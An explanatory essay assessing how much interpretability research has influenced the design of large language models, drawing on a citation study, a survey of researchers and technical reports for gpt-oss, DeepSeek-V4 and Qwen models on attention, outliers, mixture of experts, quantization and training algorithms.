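In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured the influence of interpretability research on language processing as a whole. They collected every paper from the field's two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, along with the papers they cite and the papers that cite them, for a total of 185,384. Only the conference papers had topic labels, so a classifier with 78% and 88% accuracy on two test sets assigned topics to the rest.

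Interpretability papers were well cited. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Most citations came from outside interpretability, where papers on efficient methods, machine learning and large language models cited it more often than papers on other topics did.

Mosbach and colleagues then looked at the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, automatically labels some citations as highly influential. By that measure, 22 of the 50 papers drew heavily on some interpretability work. The researchers concluded that the most-cited work acknowledges interpretability findings but is "likely not driven by them".

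Interpretability's influence was easier to find in less famous work. Of 456 papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, more than a third proposed a new method. These papers often addressed bias and reasoning, and less often pretraining and architecture.

A survey of 138 people, mostly researchers, gave a similar result. Almost all (133) considered interpretability research important, and most thought that without it the progress of the previous five years would have been slower but not impossible. 72% called it very important for work on bias, but 31% called it unimportant for engineering large language models, the worst result among the five areas in the survey. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. They may know the field better, or the others may be judging it by its famous papers rather than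 its average ones.

The study probably misses some of the influence on model engineering. It centers on two natural language processing conferences, while much of the research on architectures appears at the machine learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and much mechanistic interpretability work appears on blogs. Only one survey respondent was an industry practitioner who didn't do research, and 41% were PhD students. The data also end in 2024, before gpt-oss, Qwen's gated attention and Engram came out.

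The study's broad definition of interpretability raises its numbers. Mosbach and colleagues counted any work that aims to deepen understanding of how language systems behave, including datasets that measure stereotypes. Some of the 22 papers may therefore owe more to behavioural studies than to findings about a model's internals.

### What developers cite

Technical reports are more direct evidence because they explain the choices behind a whole model. Three of them cover leading open-weight model families of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models, the larger with 117 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* covers Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters plus lookup tables. These three reports may show more influence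 from interpretability than is typical, since the Qwen team does its own research on attention sinks.

Many design choices in mainstream models rest on what engineers call ablations, which involve training two versions of a model that differ in one choice and keeping the better one. This doesn't require looking inside either model.

| Design choice | Models | What the developers base it on |
|---|---|---|
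| Learned bias in the attention softmax | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4 | Research on attention sinks |
| Gates on what each block reads from the residual stream | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | The team's research on outliers, trained variants, stress tests |
| Limits on activations in feed-forward blocks | DeepSeek-V4 | Outliers that appeared with loss spikes, trial runs |
| Three linear attention layers for each full one | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Trained variants |
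| Tables of short token sequences | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Trained variants, loading time |
| Several parallel residual streams | DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Earlier architecture research, training stability, trained variants |
| Compressed or sparse attention | DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | The cost of long texts |
| Mixture of experts | All three | Earlier models |
| Expert weights in about 4 bits | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4 | Memory and computation |
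| Muon, a training algorithm | DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Faster and more stable training |

Only the softmax bias and the gates come with a citation of interpretability research. The limits on activations are based on a measurement of internals that DeepSeek's engineers made while fixing their own training run.

The softmax bias can be traced most clearly to these findings. DeepSeek uses the same formula as OpenAI, with one learned number per attention head, and cites both OpenAI's model card and the StreamingLLM paper for it. Neither company appears to have published a comparison with a model that lacks the bias.

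The choice between kinds of attention is more typical. The Qwen team trained three versions of a model with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. The version with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9 on nine benchmarks. Using sliding window attention in three quarters of the layers raised the average to 51.2, and using Gated DeltaNet, the linear attention described earlier, in those layers instead raised the average to 53.8. The team keeps some full attention for exact recall, and it warns that the comparison doesn't show which component caused each improvement.

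Other developers followed the same procedure. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Moonshot's KDA in test models with 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. The developers adopted KDA because of these gains.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning that covers Qwen3.5, calls the ratio of three linear layers to one full layer an "ablation-settled sweet spot" that three teams reached independently. Their independence is hard to check because laboratories read one another's reports. But the claim that ablations settled the ratio matches Moonshot's published comparison of ratios, where the choice was based on perplexity.

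### Outliers during training

The engineers looked inside their models most closely when the training loss spiked. The loss spiked repeatedly while DeepSeek's team was training DeepSeek-V4, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. The team noticed that the spikes always came with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers and that the router, which assigns tokens to experts, seemed to make the outliers worse.

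The team found two remedies by experiment. One was to choose the experts with slightly older weights than the rest of the computation uses. This takes about 20% more time, so the software switches it on only temporarily, after a spike. The other was to limit the activations in the feed-forward blocks. These blocks multiply two vectors entry by entry, and DeepSeek keeps one factor between −10 and 10 and caps the other at 10, so no product can be much larger than 100.

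Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations to this multiplication, in which both factors can grow with the input, and the cap is consistent with their explanation. But DeepSeek's team cites earlier uses of clamping and writes that it still lacks a full theoretical understanding of why its remedies work. The engineers needed to locate the outliers, as they had for quantization, but didn't need to know what caused them.

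The Qwen team had a theory of outliers, the "outlier-driven rescaling" of Qiu, Huang and colleagues, and a gate that can serve the same function as the outliers. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has four parallel residual streams, and a gate of this kind controls how much each block reads from each coordinate of each stream.

The team tested the gate by training a 28-layer model with and without it at three times the best learning rate. With the gate, spikes fell from 32 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps, and the model's largest activations were smaller than those of the ungated model at the normal learning rate. The full-scale training run then finished without a loss spike.

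The gate improved quality much less. In a separate comparison, adding it to an ordinary 28-layer model lowered the loss only from 1.789 to 1.787. The table gives the team's results for 25-billion-parameter models that differ in how they handle the residual stream.

| Residual stream | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.617 | 50.9 |
| Four streams, fixed mixing | 1.596 | 52.5 |
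| Four streams, mixing that depends on the text (constrained hyper-connections) | 1.594 | 54.5 |
| Four streams with Qwen's gate | 1.590 | 54.7 |

Nearly all of the gain came from having four streams and letting the mixture depend on the text, and both ideas came from other architecture research. The team also tried many variants of the reading step, and the best was the gate that Qiu, Huang and colleagues had already designed. Trial and error would apparently have led to that gate too, but the same people designed the gate and tested the variants, so the two results weren't independent.

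Because the gates keep the values in the residual streams within a narrow range, the software can also store them in 8 bits with almost no loss in quality, which halves the data it has to move. LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant had to work around outliers in finished models, while Qwen's design makes the outliers smaller during training.

Another observation of the model's internals led the engineers to try a change that failed. They saw that two of the four streams usually dominated at each layer, so they let each block read only the two with the highest gate values. Pretraining loss and benchmark scores hardly changed, but the model was clearly worse after post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, so the team dropped the idea. In the layer-pruning results, too, parts that looked dispensable on one test mattered on another.

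The team also analyzed what the streams do, but only after choosing the design, so the design didn't depend on this analysis. By splitting each block's input into the contributions of all earlier blocks, the team found that one stream preserves information from the first layers while the other three mostly connect nearby layers. The first layer's share of the attention input at layer 15 was 13.8% with the design, compared with 2.0% in a model without it. The analysis is close to circuits research, and the team cites Elhage and colleagues for a similar observation.

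### Where the largest efficiency gains came from

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next roughly matches its 397-billion-parameter predecessor on 14 benchmarks, with about a ninth of the training computation. Most of that saving comes from having about a third as many active parameters and training on about a third as many tokens. To compensate, the team changed the architecture, training algorithm and training settings together, so the gain has no single source. The origins of the most important techniques in current models are easier to trace.

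In gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block has 128 experts, and a router picks four of them for each token. Each token uses 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues proposed combining small expert networks with a gate in 1991, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues applied the idea to large language models in 2017. The aim was to add parameters without adding computation, and the design required no knowledge of what the experts learn.

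A fused kernel is a program that runs several steps of a computation together on the chip. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes attention in blocks that fit into the chip's fastest memory, so the chip never writes the full table of attention shares to slower memory. OpenAI used it to train gpt-oss. DeepSeek similarly fused the steps of its mixture-of-experts layers, so that chips exchange data for one group of experts while they compute the previous group. In general use, this was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as well-optimised separate steps. Such kernels leave the model's computation the same apart from rounding, so a finding about the model's internals could hardly have contributed.

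In 2024 DeepSeek introduced latent attention, which compresses keys and values by storing one short vector per token and computing the keys and values of all heads from it. DeepSeek-V4 compresses further by merging tokens, and alternates two kinds of layer. One kind merges every 4 tokens into a single cache entry, scores all the entries in 4-bit arithmetic to save compute, and attends fully only to the highest-scoring ones. For a text of a million tokens, there are 250,000 entries, of which the larger V4 model uses 1,024. The other kind merges every 128 tokens, which leaves about 7,800 entries, and attends to them all. Both kinds also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

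With a million tokens, the resulting cache takes about 2% of the memory that ordinary grouped-query attention needs in 16 bits. It takes 10% of the memory that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs, and each new token takes 27% of the computation. The team justifies the design by its savings in memory and computation. It doesn't use research on retrieval heads in its explanation, though that research suggests why a model can do without most of the cache at any moment.

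OpenAI stores the expert weights of gpt-oss in a low-precision format that averages 4.25 bits per number, with 4 bits for each number and an 8-bit scale shared by each group of 32. The larger model takes up about 65 GB in this format, compared with about 234 GB in 16 bits, so it fits on one 80 GB chip. Because each group has its own scale, a large weight makes the rounding less accurate for at most 31 others. Such formats reduce a problem described in research on outliers, but chip companies developed them mainly to save memory and time on all kinds of networks.

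Researchers at Google and DeepMind published speculative decoding in 2022 and 2023. The draft tokens that the model checks now often come from a small module that developers train together with the model to predict several tokens ahead. In tests of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with four drafting steps, the model accepted about four tokens per check on average. The method relies on a property of chips, which can check several tokens at once in little more time than they take to generate one.

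**Training algorithms.** For most of their weights, DeepSeek and Alibaba have replaced Adam with Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024 after using it to win speed contests for training small models. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, while Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix $M$ of accumulated gradients can be written as

$$M = U\,\Sigma\,V^\top$$

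where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each. Muon replaces $M$ with approximately $UV^\top$, which sets every strength to 1. If one direction has a strength of 10 and another 0.1, both now get a step of the same size, so the model also learns from weak but consistent signals.

The Qwen team fitted a new formula for the best learning rate and batch size, then trained a 156-billion-parameter model twice, once with the new settings and once with those of the previous generation. The model averaged 60.6 over seven benchmarks with the new settings and 56.4 with the old ones. The formula came from scaling runs, but the gates contributed indirectly, because the team says their stabilising effect made higher learning rates possible.

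None of these techniques began with an interpretability finding, and neither did Shazeer's multi-query attention or the paging of the KV cache. Findings about model internals have mostly contributed later, by making low precision or high learning rates less damaging.

### What outsiders can't know

The developers of the strongest closed models publish little about their architecture. OpenAI's gpt-oss card shows that the company knew about the attention-sink research and used it, but doesn't show whether its closed models have the same bias.

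Anthropic employs interpretability researchers, but its best-known use of their work is for safety. Orgad and colleagues, for example, mention that the company analyzed internal activations during a safety audit of Claude. Outsiders can't tell whether such work has also made Claude cheaper to run or more capable.

Open reports have gaps too. Engineers plot activations while fixing bugs but seldom publish the plots. When a report cites an earlier model for a technique, it may not explain what led to the technique, so a finding can spread through several models while being credited to the first company that used it. A developer may also cite a well-known paper for a design it reached by trial and error. Citation counts can therefore overstate or understate the influence of interpretability findings. The reports also describe few of the designs that failed.

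### What interpretability researchers think

Many interpretability researchers agree that their field has had little practical effect, but they disagree about whether that is a problem. Orgad and colleagues think it is, and blame incentives. They argue that researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were criticised by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

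Orgad and colleagues also blame the difficulty of the methods, unrealistically small test problems and the need for access to a model's weights. A lack of evidence is a better explanation than access for why the three technical reports cite so little interpretability research, because developers have full access to their own models. Orgad and colleagues concede that people who want to build better models need decisive proof that interpretability methods beat the alternatives with little extra effort, and that many lines of research don't have it. Their main example of how interpretability can shape future models is Mamba, which drew less on induction heads than they suggest.

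Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic. Their survey lists more than 200 papers and gives efficiency its own chapter, alongside alignment and capability. They acknowledge that bigger models, more data and more computation have driven most progress so far, but argue that this approach is running into bottlenecks and that developers should now improve models from the inside. Progress hasn't slowed since, judging by OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which has fallen much faster in 2026 than before. If scaling alone has become less effective, other methods have more than made up for it, and little public evidence suggests that interpretability was a major one.

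*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a paper from within the field, criticizes such calls. It argues that neither the "pragmatic" approach, which picks methods by how well they solve concrete safety problems, nor the "actionable" one explains how to apply its principles when designing a model. It proposes turning assumptions about what makes a model understandable into mathematical symmetries, which developers can test and build into the architecture or training. This would make models easier to interpret, which is a different goal from making them cheaper or more capable.

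Others reject practical usefulness as the standard. David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, argued in 2025 for research driven by curiosity, because nobody can predict which techniques will be useful. The history of attention sinks supports his argument, since they were first described in BERT four years before StreamingLLM used them. Several respondents to the survey by Mosbach and colleagues also objected to its premise, including one who wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me."

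Some safety researchers regard performance gains from interpretability as a harmful side effect, a worry that was also behind the 2023 forum dispute over H3. To them, a small effect on mainstream engineering is good news. Orgad and colleagues disagree and want the field to count gains in both safety and performance.

The latest large survey, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, focuses on whether understanding models makes them safer, rather than on model engineering. It covers editing a model's knowledge, steering its behaviour and monitoring it, and includes opportunity cost among the risks of the research. Its history of the field begins the modern era with the visualisations by Zeiler and Fergus, and credits them with showing that early layers detect edges and deeper ones respond to more complex patterns. The history doesn't mention that they used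 the visualisations to build a better network.
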